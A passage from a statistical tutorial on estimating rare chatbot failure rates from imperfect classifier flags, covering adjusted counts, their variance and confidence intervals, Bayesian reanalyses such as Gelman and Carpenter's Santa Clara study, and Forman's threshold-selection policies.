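| 1% | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20 |

As the prevalence falls, the TPR's contribution to the standard error shrinks in proportion, while the FPR's levels off at about 0.2 percentage points. At a true rate of 0.1%, the standard error is therefore about twice the rate the developer wants to measure.

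Classifying more traffic would barely help. As the prevalence approaches zero, the flag rate approaches the FPR, so the first and third terms of the variance have almost the same numerator and differ mainly in sample size. With 1,000,000 unlabelled conversations and 2,000 labelled harmless ones, the FPR term approaches 500 times the flag-rate term. Even if the developer classified ten million conversations, the total standard error would still round to 0.20 points. To reduce it, the developer needs more labelled harmless conversations or a lower FPR, for example from a stricter flagging threshold that doesn't miss too many real failures.

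Some published variance formulas leave out the terms that matter most here. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives a variance for the adjusted count that covers only sampling error in the unlabelled data, in effect treating the TPR and FPR as known. For the running example, this formula gives a standard error of 0.009 points, less than a twentieth of the value with all terms included. A developer who used it would report a 95% interval less than 0.04 points wide around an estimate that could easily be wrong by 0.2 points.

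### Negative estimates and clipping

With an FPR of 0.5%, the developer should expect ten false positives among the 2,000 harmless validation conversations. If there are exactly ten, the adjusted count is 0.1%, which is the true rate. With eleven, it falls to 0.04%, and with twelve, to −0.03%. The chance of twelve or more is about 30%, so about three in ten developers who follow this procedure correctly would get a negative estimate. Another two in ten would find seven or fewer and report a failure rate of 0.29% or more, about three times the true rate.

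Clipping negative values to zero, as Forman does, improves a single estimate, because zero is always closer to the true prevalence than a negative value is. But averaging or comparing clipped estimates causes problems.

Suppose the developer draws a fresh validation set each month while the true rate stays at 0.1%. The unclipped estimates scatter widely, but they average about 0.1% because the low ones offset the high ones. Clipping raises only the low ones, which brings the average up to about 0.14%. Even if there were no failures, the clipped estimates would average 0.08%. Clipped estimates also understate improvements. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.05%, their average falls by only about a quarter, from 0.14% to 0.11%.

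Reusing one validation set causes a different problem, because its error carries over into every estimate. Suppose the set happened to contain twelve false positives, so the developer subtracts 0.6% every day instead of 0.5%. Every estimate is then too low by about 0.13 percentage points. A dashboard that clips negative estimates to zero shows zero until the true rate passes 0.126%, however many days the developer averages. If the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the displayed figure goes from zero to 0.07%, so a growing problem looks like a new one.

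The unclipped estimates for those two days are −0.03% and 0.07%. Both are wrong, but the difference between them, 0.1 percentage points, is right because the error in the FPR estimate is the same on both days and cancels. The remaining error is mostly sampling error in the two flag rates, about 0.014 points with a million conversations a day. A developer can therefore detect a change of 0.1 points confidently, even if it can't tell whether the level is 0.05% or 0.3%. This holds only if the classifier's actual FPR is the same on both days and the estimates are left unclipped. Clipping the first estimate to zero would reduce the measured change to 0.07 points.

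An error shared by both estimates distorts the relative change between them. If the validation set had contained eight false positives, the estimates would be 0.23% and 0.33%. Neither needs clipping and the difference is still 0.1 points, but the rate appears to have risen by less than half when it actually doubled. To track trends, the developer should keep negative estimates and compare differences in percentage points, clipping an estimate only when reporting it on its own.

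### Confidence intervals for the adjusted count

The simplest interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors from the delta method. For the first Santa Clara data, this gives 0.2% to 2.1%, which excludes zero even though the control data could not rule out a prevalence of zero. The formula fails because it uses the measured FPR to calculate that FPR's own uncertainty. Two false positives in 401 give a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, but if the true FPR were 1.5%, the standard error would be 0.61 points. So when the measured FPR is too low by chance, the prevalence estimate is too high and its interval is too narrow.

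The extreme case is a validation set with no false positives, such as Stanford's 30 negative samples. The variance formula then gives the FPR zero uncertainty. A bootstrap has the same defect, because resampling 30 negative results always produces 30 negative results.

Lang and Reiczigel (2014) proposed an interval that guards against this. It adds a few imaginary observations to the data, then uses the same three sources of variance. The steps for a 95% interval are as follows.

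1. Add about 1.9 flagged and 1.9 unflagged items to the survey sample.
2. Add one flagged and one unflagged item to the known failures, and do the same for the known harmless items.
3. Calculate the adjusted count and its standard error from these enlarged samples.
4. Shift the centre very slightly to allow for error in the TPR and FPR, then go 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

Two false positives among 401 controls become three among 403, and none among 30 becomes one among 32, so the adjusted FPR is never zero. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* used this method and notes that it requires the validation sample sizes. A published TPR and FPR alone are not enough to calculate the interval.

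The table shows the results of both methods for the unweighted Santa Clara survey, with participants treated as independent. Negative limits appear unchanged because they show how far the data are from excluding zero.

| False positives among controls | Adjusted count | Delta-method interval | Lang–Reiczigel interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 401 (first version) | 1.2% | 0.2% to 2.1% | −0.2% to 2.1% |
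| 3 of 401 (with the manufacturer's corrected count) | 0.9% | −0.2% to 2.0% | −0.6% to 1.9% |
| 16 of 3,324 (revision) | 1.2% | 0.7% to 1.8% | 0.7% to 1.9% |

The first row is the only one where the methods differ on whether the interval includes zero, and its FPR is estimated from only two false positives. With 16 false positives, the imaginary observations have little effect. Lang and Reiczigel's interval still assumes that the controls resemble the uninfected participants, so it can't resolve the dispute about differences between laboratories.

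In the running example, the interval is −0.37% to 0.44%. After classifying a million conversations and labelling 4,000, the developer can say only that the failure rate is probably below 0.44%. This bound is still useful because it is lower than the raw flag rate of 0.58%.

Test inversion is another way to build an interval. For each possible prevalence, it checks whether some plausible combination of TPR and FPR would make the observed counts unsurprising. The interval contains every prevalence that passes. This method doesn't assume that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when there are only a few false positives. However, it takes more computation and still assumes that the controls are representative.

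### When the correction does more harm than good

Adjusting the count replaces a large bias with a large variance, which does not always make the estimate more accurate. Greiner (2003) showed that the adjusted estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw flag rate, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a study of language models used as graders. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Greiner derived the result from a more detailed approximation than the delta method and confirmed it by simulation.

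In the running example, the raw flag rate is 0.48 points too high and has almost no sampling error, so its typical error is 0.48 points. The adjusted count has almost no bias and a typical error of 0.20 points. The correction therefore more than halves the error, even though it often gives a negative estimate.

But if the developer has only 200 harmless conversations on which to measure the FPR, the typical error of the adjusted count is 0.63 points, which is larger than that of the unadjusted count. The two errors are equal at about 340 harmless conversations, among which the developer should expect fewer than two false positives. For a reasonably good classifier and a prevalence near zero, the correction is likely to reduce the error once the validation set is large enough to contain several false positives, but may increase it if the expected number is one or fewer.

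The correction can also make the estimate worse when prevalence is around 2.4%, because this classifier's raw flag rate is already unbiased there. Even with 2,000 harmless conversations, the raw flag rate is more accurate than the adjusted count at prevalences between about 1.5% and 3.4%.

A poor classifier increases the variance because the formula divides by (TPR − FPR)². Fiedler credits Lang and Reiczigel with establishing this relationship. If the running example had a TPR of 40% instead of 80% and the same FPR, the standard error would roughly double to 0.4 points.

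However, mean squared error is a poor way to compare estimates when the true rate is this low. In the running example, a program that reported zero failures every day without reading any conversations would have a typical error of only 0.1 points. It would score better on this measure than both the raw flag rate and the adjusted count, but it would still report zero if the failure rate rose tenfold.

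## A Bayesian reanalysis, and credible intervals near zero

The adjusted count goes negative because its formula doesn't restrict the prevalence to between 0 and 1. A Bayesian analysis builds that limit in. It treats the prevalence, TPR and FPR as three unknowns and starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, the probability of all the observed counts under each combination of values, and rescaling the result gives the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability.

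Gelman and Carpenter (2020) applied this approach to the Santa Clara antibody survey in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. They concluded that the data were compatible both with the Stanford team's claims and with an infection rate close to zero.

### One model for the survey and the controls

Their simplest model has one line for each set of counts. With n people surveyed, n₁ known positive samples and n₀ known negative samples,

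- positives in the survey ~ Binomial(n, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × prevalence);
- positives among known positives ~ Binomial(n₁, TPR);
- positives among known negatives ~ Binomial(n₀, FPR);
- prevalence, TPR and FPR ~ Uniform(0, 1).

The last line is the prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The survey count alone can't determine three unknowns, since a positive rate of 1.5% could come from many infections and a test that misses most of them, or from no infections and an FPR of 1.5%. The control samples narrow the possibilities. Software then draws thousands of combinations of the three unknowns from the posterior, and the spread of their prevalences gives the credible interval. Each draw has its own FPR, so the interval includes the uncertainty about the FPR without a separate variance formula.

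The 95% interval for the first version of the survey was 0 to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) reran the model in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* and got 0.09% to 1.8%. The difference matters less than it seems to, because both are the shortest interval that holds 95% of the posterior, and the posterior density at zero is nearly the same as at 1.8%. The interval can therefore shift by a tenth of a percentage point without getting noticeably longer, and small details of the computation determine whether it includes zero.

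### Letting the error rates vary between studies

The 13 sets of negative controls that the Stanford team pooled in its revision don't look like results from a test with one fixed FPR. In the counts that Gelman and Vehtari list, seven of the sets, with a total of 2,412 samples, had no false positives. Four small sets had 11 false positives in 341 samples, a rate of 3.2%, which is twice the rate of positives in the survey. If the FPR had been the pooled rate of 0.48% in every set, the largest set (1,102 samples) would have had only a 0.5% chance of having no false positives.

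Gelman and Carpenter therefore gave each study j its own error rates, drawn from a common distribution:

logit(specificity in study j) ~ Normal(μ, σ), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)).

The logit maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, where a normal distribution can be used. The mean μ describes a typical study, and the standard deviation σ describes how much studies differ. The TPR has its own μ and σ. A model with this extra layer is called hierarchical, and it needs a prior for σ. Gelman and Carpenter tried two half-normal priors, which are bell curves cut off at zero, with scales of 1 and 0.3.

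| Model | Control data | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Same error rates everywhere | First version | 0 to 1.8% |
| Rates vary, weak prior on σ (scale 1) | Revision | 0 to 16% |
| Rates vary, stronger prior on σ (scale 0.3) | Revision | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The weak-prior model allows an infection rate of 16%, even though only 1.5% of people tested positive, because it allows the TPR in the survey to be as low as 6.5%. At that TPR, an infection rate of 16% would produce a positive rate of about 1%. The model allows such a low TPR because only three studies measured it, too few to show how much it varies. Gelman and Carpenter did not believe that the test could be so poor, so they adopted the stronger prior, which implies that the TPR in a new study would usually lie between about 78% and 87%.

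The median estimate was 1.6% under both priors, so the choice of prior changed only the interval. Gelman and Vehtari tested the model's sensitivity by slightly strengthening or weakening one component of the weak-prior model at a time. The prevalence estimate was about eight times as sensitive to the priors on the average error rates as to the evidence from the survey.

Gelman and Carpenter defend their use of priors on the grounds that pooling the controls, as the Stanford team did, is equivalent to setting σ to zero, which is a stronger assumption than either of their priors. They also report that a non-Bayesian analysis by the statistician Will Fithian reached the same conclusion, that the survey doesn't rule out a rate of zero once the specificity can vary.

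The argument applies to a chatbot developer whose labelled conversations come from an earlier month or another product. Suppose the FPR in deployment can differ from the validated 0.5% by a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logit scale. It then has about a two-thirds chance of being between 0.37% and 0.67%. After the adjustment, that range is 0.38 percentage points wide, almost four times the true failure rate of 0.1%. Labelling more conversations from the same source would not narrow it, but labelling several separate samples would at least show how much the FPR varies.

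Gelman and Carpenter also propose a replacement for the survey's unstable weights. Splitting the county by sex, ethnicity, age and zip code gives 1,856 groups, far more than the 50 positive tests. Their model uses regression to estimate the infection rate in each group, pulling the estimates for sparse groups towards the average. It then averages these rates, weighting each group by its true share of the population. They could test the model only on simulated data because the individual records were not public.

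### Why the posterior piles up against zero

In the running example, with the validation set from the previous section, the classifier wrongly flagged ten of 2,000 harmless conversations. The million unlabelled conversations give a flag rate of 0.58%, which is precise enough that each possible FPR corresponds to almost exactly one prevalence. The prevalence is 0.1% if the FPR is 0.5%, and 0.35% if the FPR is 0.3%. Any FPR above 0.58% would require a negative prevalence.

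The validation set alone, with a uniform prior, gives a 39% chance that the FPR is above 0.58%. The full model excludes those values and spreads their probability over the rest, so the posterior for prevalence is a bell-like curve with its left side cut off at zero. The curve peaks at 0.1% but is still 89% as high at zero, so the data barely distinguish 1,000 failures from none.

With twelve false positives instead of ten, the adjusted count would be negative. The posterior would be highest at zero and fall from there, with 95% of its probability below 0.31%. Reporting this is more useful than reporting a negative rate or a rate clipped to zero, because it shows how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

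When the likelihood is this flat near zero, the prior on prevalence strongly affects the result. The table compares the flat prior with two sceptical priors, Beta(1, 999) and Beta(1, 9999), which peak at zero and have means of 0.1% and 0.01%. Each entry is an upper bound on prevalence with 95% of the posterior probability below it. The last column assumes 100 false positives among 20,000 harmless conversations.

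| Prior on prevalence | Prior alone | With 2,000 negatives | With 20,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 95% | 0.37% | 0.20% |
| Sceptical, mean 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.23% | 0.17% |
| Very sceptical, mean 0.01% | 0.030% | 0.031% | 0.036% |

With 2,000 validated negatives, the moderately sceptical developer's bound falls only from 0.30% to 0.23%, and the median only from 0.069% to 0.066%. The very sceptical developer learns almost nothing and reports a bound of 0.031%, less than a third of the true rate. Even 20,000 negatives don't correct this, because the data are then only about three times as likely at a prevalence of 0.1% as at zero, while the prior strongly favours values near zero.

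A flat prior isn't neutral either, because it gives prevalences below 0.1% only a one-in-a-thousand chance, a strange assumption for a developer who expects failures to be rare. A prior proportional to 1/prevalence, which treats every tenfold range as equally plausible, can't be used here because the likelihood doesn't fall to zero as the prevalence does. The prior times the likelihood then has an infinite integral near zero, so no posterior exists. A developer should therefore base the prior on evidence, such as an audit of an earlier version, and publish the bound under at least one other prior.

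Priors matter even more when they replace validation data altogether. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared a security organisation's list of the main risks in language-model software with public incident reports. Three language models sorted 6,639 reports into categories, and a Bayesian model corrected the counts for precision and recall. For 16 of the 20 categories, they had no direct measurement of recall on incidents reported as AI harms, so the model used a prior with a mean of about 1%. Dividing a count by 1% multiplies it by 100, and that factor comes entirely from the prior. In another category, only one label was checked, and the 90% interval for precision ran from 3% to 78%. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that this estimate reflects how little they measured.

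### Choosing an interval near zero

An equal-tailed 95% interval cuts off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the posterior. If the prior spreads its probability smoothly over positive prevalences, some of the posterior always lies just above zero, so the lower limit is always greater than zero, even if the classifier flagged nothing.

With the flat prior, the equal-tailed interval for the running example is 0.009% to 0.41%. With twelve false positives in validation, it is 0.005% to 0.35%. The method produces a positive lower limit from any data, so a positive limit is not evidence that failures exist.

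A highest-density interval instead contains the values with the highest posterior density, which makes it the shortest interval with the required probability when the posterior has a single peak. It includes zero whenever the density there is higher than at the interval's upper end. In the running example, the interval is 0 to 0.37%, and its upper end matches the upper bound in the table. In such cases it's clearer to report a rate "below 0.37%" than to give a two-sided interval. Once there is enough data to make the density at zero negligible, the equal-tailed and highest-density intervals nearly agree and either will do.

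However, the highest-density interval depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, its endpoints change and it can't include zero, which is infinitely far away. For this reason, Gelman and Carpenter used equal-tailed intervals for a plot on that scale. No interval from a smooth prior can test whether the rate is exactly zero, because such a prior gives that single value a probability of zero from the start. An exact zero is rarely plausible for a chatbot with millions of users anyway, and an upper bound is more useful in practice because it shows how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

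A 95% credible interval also isn't guaranteed to contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies, a property called coverage. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that credible intervals generally guarantee coverage only in the limit of large samples. *Approximate posterior calibration* explains that they do guarantee the right coverage on average over true values drawn from the prior. In the running example, the bound from the flat prior would lie above the true rate of 0.1% in practically every repetition. The bound from the very sceptical prior would never do so, since even a validation set of 2,000 with no false positives would raise it only to 0.036%. Yet both have 95% coverage when averaged over their own priors. A developer should therefore simulate the whole procedure at each low rate that matters and check the coverage there.

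### Several classes at once

A platform may want the rates of harassment, self-harm and fabricated facts from one classifier that sometimes confuses them. Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, extend the model to any number of classes. They treat the classifier as a black box and use only its outputs. If φ(l, k) is the probability that an item of true class l receives output k, the expected share of output k in the unlabelled data is

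share of output k = Σ over l of φ(l, k) × prevalence of class l.

With two classes, this reduces to the flag-rate equation and Gelman and Carpenter's simple model. Black-box shift estimation, a related method without priors, solves these equations by inverting the matrix φ and can return negative prevalences. Ziegler and Czyż instead compute a posterior without inverting a matrix. If the classifier can't tell two classes apart, the posterior for each class's prevalence stays wide.

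They demonstrated this on 500 labelled and 500 unlabelled items from three simulated classes, two of which produced almost the same classifier outputs. The posterior gave a good estimate of the combined share of the two similar classes but left the split between them uncertain. Black-box shift estimation gave negative probabilities on the same problem.

The computation needs only three sets of totals, known as sufficient statistics because they hold all the information that the model can use:

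- the number of labelled items in each true class;
- the number of labelled items with each combination of true class and output;
- the number of unlabelled items with each output.

Once the classifier has run, a million conversations therefore take no longer to analyse than a thousand. Ziegler and Czyż also prove that the most probable values under the posterior approach the true values as both datasets grow. The proof assumes label shift, a classifier whose outputs distinguish all the classes, and a true prevalence above zero for every class.

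In the simulations, the Bayesian estimates were about as accurate as the established corrections, and all of these methods were much more accurate than classify-and-count when the class mix changed strongly. The competing methods gave no intervals, so the comparisons used only the most probable value from each posterior and do not show how often the credible intervals contain the true value. The default setup had five classes and 500 unlabelled items, and the rarest class in any simulation had a prevalence of about 1.6%.

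Some of their reassuring results therefore don't apply to rare failures. They found that the errors were still tolerable when the classifier's accuracy differed by up to five percentage points between the labelled and unlabelled data. But at a prevalence of 0.1%, a change of 0.1 points in the FPR can reduce the estimate to zero. One of the priors they tested, which they call weakly informative, assigns no probability density to a prevalence of zero. Using it for the prevalence in the running example would move the most probable value from 0.1% to 0.23%.

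### Narrower intervals from the classifier's scores

Most classifiers produce a score, and turning it into a yes-or-no flag discards information. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), by Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, presents Precise Quantifier, a method that keeps more of it. The method sorts the scores into eight bins, each holding an equal number of validation items, and estimates how failures and harmless items are distributed over the bins. The unlabelled data should then be a mixture of the two distributions, and the weight on the failure distribution is the prevalence. This is close to Ziegler and Czyż's model with two classes and eight outputs, but Precise Quantifier adds a step that estimates the share of failures in the particular sample rather than in the population it came from.

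Igiraneza and colleagues compared 90% intervals from their method, Precise Quantifier, with those from Ziegler and Czyż's model and bootstrapped versions of other quantifiers. They used simulated data, HIV antibody resistance data, product and film reviews, and datasets from quantification contests. Precise Quantifier generally gave the narrowest intervals without losing coverage. In the simulations, its advantage appeared when the classifier was strong and the validation set was more than half the size of the unlabelled sample. Using 16 or 32 bins sometimes reduced coverage, particularly with very weak or very strong classifiers.

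A platform monitoring rare failures has the opposite balance of data. In the running example, the validation set is 0.4% of the size of the unlabelled sample. Scores can still help, since few harmless conversations may reach the top bin, but the developer has to know how few. If none of the 2,000 harmless validation conversations falls in that bin, the upper bound from the rule of three is 0.15% of harmless traffic, which is more than the entire failure rate. The method's flat prior also acts like one imaginary harmless conversation in every bin, which alone puts the expected share of harmless traffic in the top bin at 0.05%.

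The coverage results provide little evidence about this range. For all but the contest datasets, Igiraneza and colleagues tested prevalences from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point, with ten samples at each, so the only value below 1% was zero. At zero, the equal-tailed interval from Ziegler and Czyż's model must miss the true value every time because its lower limit is always positive. Those ten misses are only 1% of the 1,010 samples, so they hardly affect overall coverage. Precise Quantifier's interval can include zero because the method estimates the number of failures in a finite sample, which may be none.

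The contest datasets include prevalences between 0 and 1%, but each sample has only 250 items, so a prevalence below 1% means at most two positives. The results also average over the full range of prevalences, so a method could have poor coverage at every prevalence below 1% and still appear to have good coverage overall.

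## Forman's experiments on where to set the threshold

A classifier that produces scores flags an item when its score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the TPR and the FPR. If the developer knows both rates exactly, the adjusted count is correct on average at any threshold where the two rates differ, but it varies far more at some thresholds than at others. George Forman, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, spent several years looking for thresholds that give reliable counts. He had in mind uses such as a help centre tracking how many of its calls concern hard-drive problems.

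### The 2005 tests

Forman built 21 tasks from four collections of newspaper articles, other documents and medical abstracts. In each task, a classifier had to recognise one topic. He set aside 200 positives and 1,000 negatives for training and used subsets of them, the smallest with 10 positives and 100 negatives. He made test sets from the remaining documents, with prevalences from 5% to 95%. To estimate the TPR and FPR, he split the training data into 50 parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other 49.

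Forman compared classify-and-count and the adjusted count with a mixture model, which needs no threshold. Like Precise Quantifier, it models the test scores as a mixture of the two classes' score distributions and finds the proportions that fit best.

With ten positive training examples, the mixture model's estimates were off by about six percentage points on average, and the other two methods were much less accurate. With 50 or more, the mixture model's error fell to about two points, and the adjusted count matched it at 200. Classify-and-count did not converge on the true proportion of positives however much training data it had. On test sets with 20% positives, it did best when about 30% of the training items were positive, so training on the same proportion of positives as the test set would not have removed the error.

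With 50 training positives, the ranking changed on test sets with few positives, where the adjusted count beat the mixture model because the mixture model slightly overestimated throughout. An average error of two percentage points is also twenty times the 0.1% failure rate in the running example. Forman searched for the best mix in steps of half a percentage point, so the smallest non-zero estimate his mixture model could produce was five times that rate. His later tests, published in 2008, included classes that made up only 1% of the items.

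### Four threshold policies

A classifier trained for accuracy on data with few positives tends to label items negative. In *Computing a Count of Cases in a Class*, a patent filed in 2006, Forman and Suermondt (2009) give the example of a training set with about 2% positives. The classifier flags nothing at its default threshold, so its TPR and FPR are both zero, and the adjusted count, which divides by TPR − FPR, is undefined. A classifier that flags only a few items is hardly better, because its TPR − FPR is small. They propose choosing a threshold that improves the count, even if it makes the individual labels less accurate.

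Forman (2006), in *Quantifying trends accurately despite classifier error and class imbalance*, proposed several ways of choosing it:

- **X** sets the threshold where the FPR equals the miss rate, 1 − TPR. This avoids the extremes, where one of the two error rates is close to 100%.
- **Max** sets it where TPR − FPR is largest, which makes the denominator of the adjusted count as large as possible.
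- **T50** sets it where the TPR is one half. The threshold is then the median score of the known positives, which a few odd scores can't move far.
- **Median Sweep** calculates an adjusted count at many thresholds and reports the median. It leaves out thresholds where TPR − FPR is no more than 1/4, since estimates there are erratic.

Software does not always follow the last definition. QuaPy, an open-source Python library for quantification, applies the 1/4 rule only in a variant called MS2, while its plain MS leaves out only thresholds where TPR and FPR are equal. QuaPy also takes its candidate thresholds from the validation scores, whereas Kloos and colleagues define Median Sweep over the scores of the unlabelled items, a difference that matters a great deal when failures are rare.

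QuaPy's documentation justifies the policies by their larger denominators, even if they produce many more false positives. This makes sense when positives are scarce in the training data and the default threshold is too strict. But when failures are scarce in the traffic being measured, the extra false positives make the estimate considerably worse.

### A criterion for rare failures

The variance formula for the adjusted count shows how expensive. The flag rate f contributes a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/n) / (TPR − FPR). The sample size n is the same at every threshold, and when the flag rate is small, 1 − f is close to 1. The best threshold for a rare class is therefore approximately the one that minimises

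√(flag rate) / (TPR − FPR).

Max sets the threshold using only the denominator. If nearly all flags are false and the FPR is much smaller than the TPR, the criterion is roughly √FPR / TPR, so a stricter threshold that halves the TPR is worthwhile if it cuts the FPR by more than a factor of four. Once most flags are correct, the flag rate is about TPR × prevalence and the criterion becomes √(prevalence / TPR), so an even stricter threshold only adds noise because it lowers the TPR.

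Suppose the scores of harmless conversations are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of failures have the same distribution but with mean 2.5. This classifier is weaker than the one in the running example. The prevalence is still 0.1%, and the developer classifies a million conversations. The table gives the standard error from the flag rate alone, in percentage points.

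| Policy | Cut-off | TPR | FPR | Failures flagged | Harmless flagged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Max | 1.25 | 89% | 10.6% | 894 | 105,544 | 0.039 |
| T50 | 2.5 | 50% | 0.62% | 500 | 6,203 | 0.017 |
| Rare-class criterion | 3.4 | 18% | 0.034% | 184 | 337 | 0.012 |
| Stricter still | 4.0 | 6.7% | 0.003% | 67 | 32 | 0.015 |

X and Max give the same cut-off here because the two score distributions have the same shape. Moving from that cut-off to 3.4 reduces the standard error as much as classifying ten times as many conversations would, even though the classifier then misses more than four-fifths of the failures. Any cut-off from 3.0 to 3.8 gives a standard error within 10% of the minimum.

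The best cut-off rises as failures become rarer, from about 2.7 at a prevalence of 1% to about 4 at 0.01%. At 1%, T50 is practically as good as the best cut-off. A policy that works at 1% may therefore not suit a class ten or a hundred times rarer.

Whether 3.4 is stricter than the classifier's default threshold depends on the training data. A classifier trained on equal numbers of failures and harmless conversations would put its threshold at 1.25, so the developer should raise it to 3.4. If 0.1% of the training items were failures, the most accurate threshold would be about 4.0, and the developer should lower it slightly to 3.4. Training data is more often enriched with failures, which makes the default much too lax for counting.

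Forman and Suermondt also describe a rule from medical decision-making. An ROC curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, and the rule selects the point where the curve's slope equals the ratio of negatives to positives, adjusted for how bad each kind of mistake is. With 2% positives, the slope should be 49 if both mistakes are equally bad. If missing a positive is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the slope should be about 1, which is where TPR − FPR is largest. But the rule needs the ratio of negatives to positives, which is what the developer is trying to find out. *Quantification oriented learning based on reliable classifiers* credits Forman with pointing out that, for this reason, such methods can't be used to estimate class shares. The rare-class criterion avoids this circularity because the developer can observe the flag rate at every threshold without labels.

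### Averaging over many thresholds

With Median Sweep, the developer doesn't have to choose one threshold. According to the *MS* page in the documentation for mlquantify, another Python library, taking the median reduces the variance that comes from relying on a single threshold. The reduction is limited because all the estimates use the same conversations, so their errors are strongly correlated.

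For rare failures, the exclusion rule removes the most useful thresholds. In the example, TPR − FPR exceeds 1/4 only between about −0.67 and 3.17, so Median Sweep discards the estimate at 3.4. If the candidate thresholds are the scores of the unlabelled conversations, almost all of them come from harmless conversations, and half of those left after the exclusion rule lie below 0.32. At thresholds that low, the classifier flags more than a third of harmless traffic, and a single adjusted count has a standard error of 0.079 points or more. Taking the candidates from a validation set with equal numbers of failures and harmless conversations, as QuaPy would, raises the median remaining threshold to 1.25.

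The median has an advantage over the mean when estimates are close to zero. QuaPy clips each adjusted count to the range from 0 to 1 before taking the median. Clipping raises negative estimates to 0, which would make the mean too high. It keeps the estimates in the same order, so the median changes only if it was itself out of range.

Kloos and colleagues wanted a version of Median Sweep whose bias and variance they could calculate. Their Continuous Sweep fits a smooth distribution, such as a normal curve, to the scores of each class and reads the TPR and FPR from the fitted curves. It then takes the mean of the adjusted counts over a whole interval of thresholds:

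estimate = 1/(b − a) × ∫ₐᵇ (adjusted count at threshold t) dt,

where a and b are the thresholds at which the fitted TPR − FPR equals 1/4. They prove that this estimate is unbiased if the two score distributions are known exactly. They also derive its variance, which they use to replace the arbitrary 1/4 with the value that minimises it.

In three simulation studies, Continuous Sweep outperformed Median Sweep and the other methods that correct a count with error rates. It was competitive with the two best methods that match whole distributions of scores. On data from a quantification contest, all of these methods performed similarly.

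These results don't show that the method suits very rare failures. In the example, the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.039 points with the 1/4 rule, the same as with Max alone. Using the best value instead of 1/4 only reduces it to about 0.033. The interval always contains the Max threshold and extends in both directions, so widening it to include strict thresholds, where the estimate is precise, also brings in lax ones, where the estimate is noisy.

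Schumacher and colleagues included X, Max, T50 and Median Sweep in their comparison of 24 methods on 40 datasets. Median Sweep was among the best methods when there were only two classes, but it lost this advantage when there were more. The usual way to extend it is to estimate each class against all the others and rescale the results to add up to 100%, as in Forman and Suermondt's patent. Schumacher and colleagues found that this approach was not competitive, even when it used Median Sweep. A platform that wants separate rates for several kinds of harm therefore can't assume that the two-class ranking applies. Kloos and colleagues add that the good average result is not enough to tell when Median Sweep works well.

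### Measuring error rates at a strict threshold

The example's calculations treat the TPR and FPR as known. With 2,000 harmless validation conversations, uncertainty about the FPR contributes a standard error of 0.87 points at the Max threshold, 0.36 at T50 and 0.22 at the strict threshold of 3.4. The strict threshold still performs best, but a standard error describes its uncertainty poorly.

At a threshold of 3.4, the developer should expect 0.67 false positives among the 2,000 harmless validation conversations. In 51% of validation sets there will be none, and the adjusted count will be about 0.28%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.1%. Another 34% will have exactly one, which gives an estimate of 0.01%. The remaining 15% will have two or more, which gives −0.26% or lower. No validation result gives an estimate near the true rate. To expect 30 false positives, the developer would need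 about 89,000 harmless conversations.

The TPR has the same problem if there are few known failures. If the developer has only ten, as in Forman's smallest training sets, fewer than two on average would score above 3.4. There is a 13% chance that none would, and the developer would then measure a TPR of zero.

Fitted curves can help because they use all the scores, not just the few above the threshold. If harmless scores are normal, fitting a normal curve to the 2,000 validation scores reduces the FPR's contribution to the estimate's error, at a threshold of 3.4, from 0.22 points to about 0.04. But the fit depends mainly on ordinary conversations, even though unusual ones determine the FPR at a strict threshold. Suppose one harmless conversation in 200 is a near-miss that receives the same scores as a failure. A normal curve with the right mean and standard deviation then puts the FPR at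 0.04% when it is actually 0.13%, and the developer would report a failure rate of 0.55% instead of 0.1%. Such a small group is easy to overlook in a plot of the scores.

Choosing the threshold and measuring the error rates on the same validation items biases the measured rates, because the choice favours thresholds at which the classifier happened to do well on those items. In an extreme case, a developer sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring harmless item, so the measured FPR is zero. Whatever the shape of the score distribution, a new harmless conversation has on average a 1 in 2,001 chance of scoring higher than all 2,000 harmless validation items, so the true FPR averages about 0.05%. At a threshold with that FPR, the classifier catches 21% of failures, and a developer who subtracts nothing for false positives would estimate a failure rate of 0.33%.

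QuaPy takes the threshold, TPR and FPR from the same validation scores, so its single-threshold policies can have this bias, though usually in a milder form. The developer can avoid it by choosing the threshold on one part of the validation set and measuring the error rates on the rest. This leaves fewer items for each step, which is a problem when the FPR already depends on one or two conversations.

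Strict thresholds offer some protection when harmless traffic changes. If all harmless scores rise by a tenth of a standard deviation after validation, the adjusted count overestimates prevalence by 2.5 percentage points at the Max threshold, 0.4 at T50 and 0.08 at a threshold of 3.4. Median Sweep with thresholds taken from the unlabelled scores would overestimate it by about six points.

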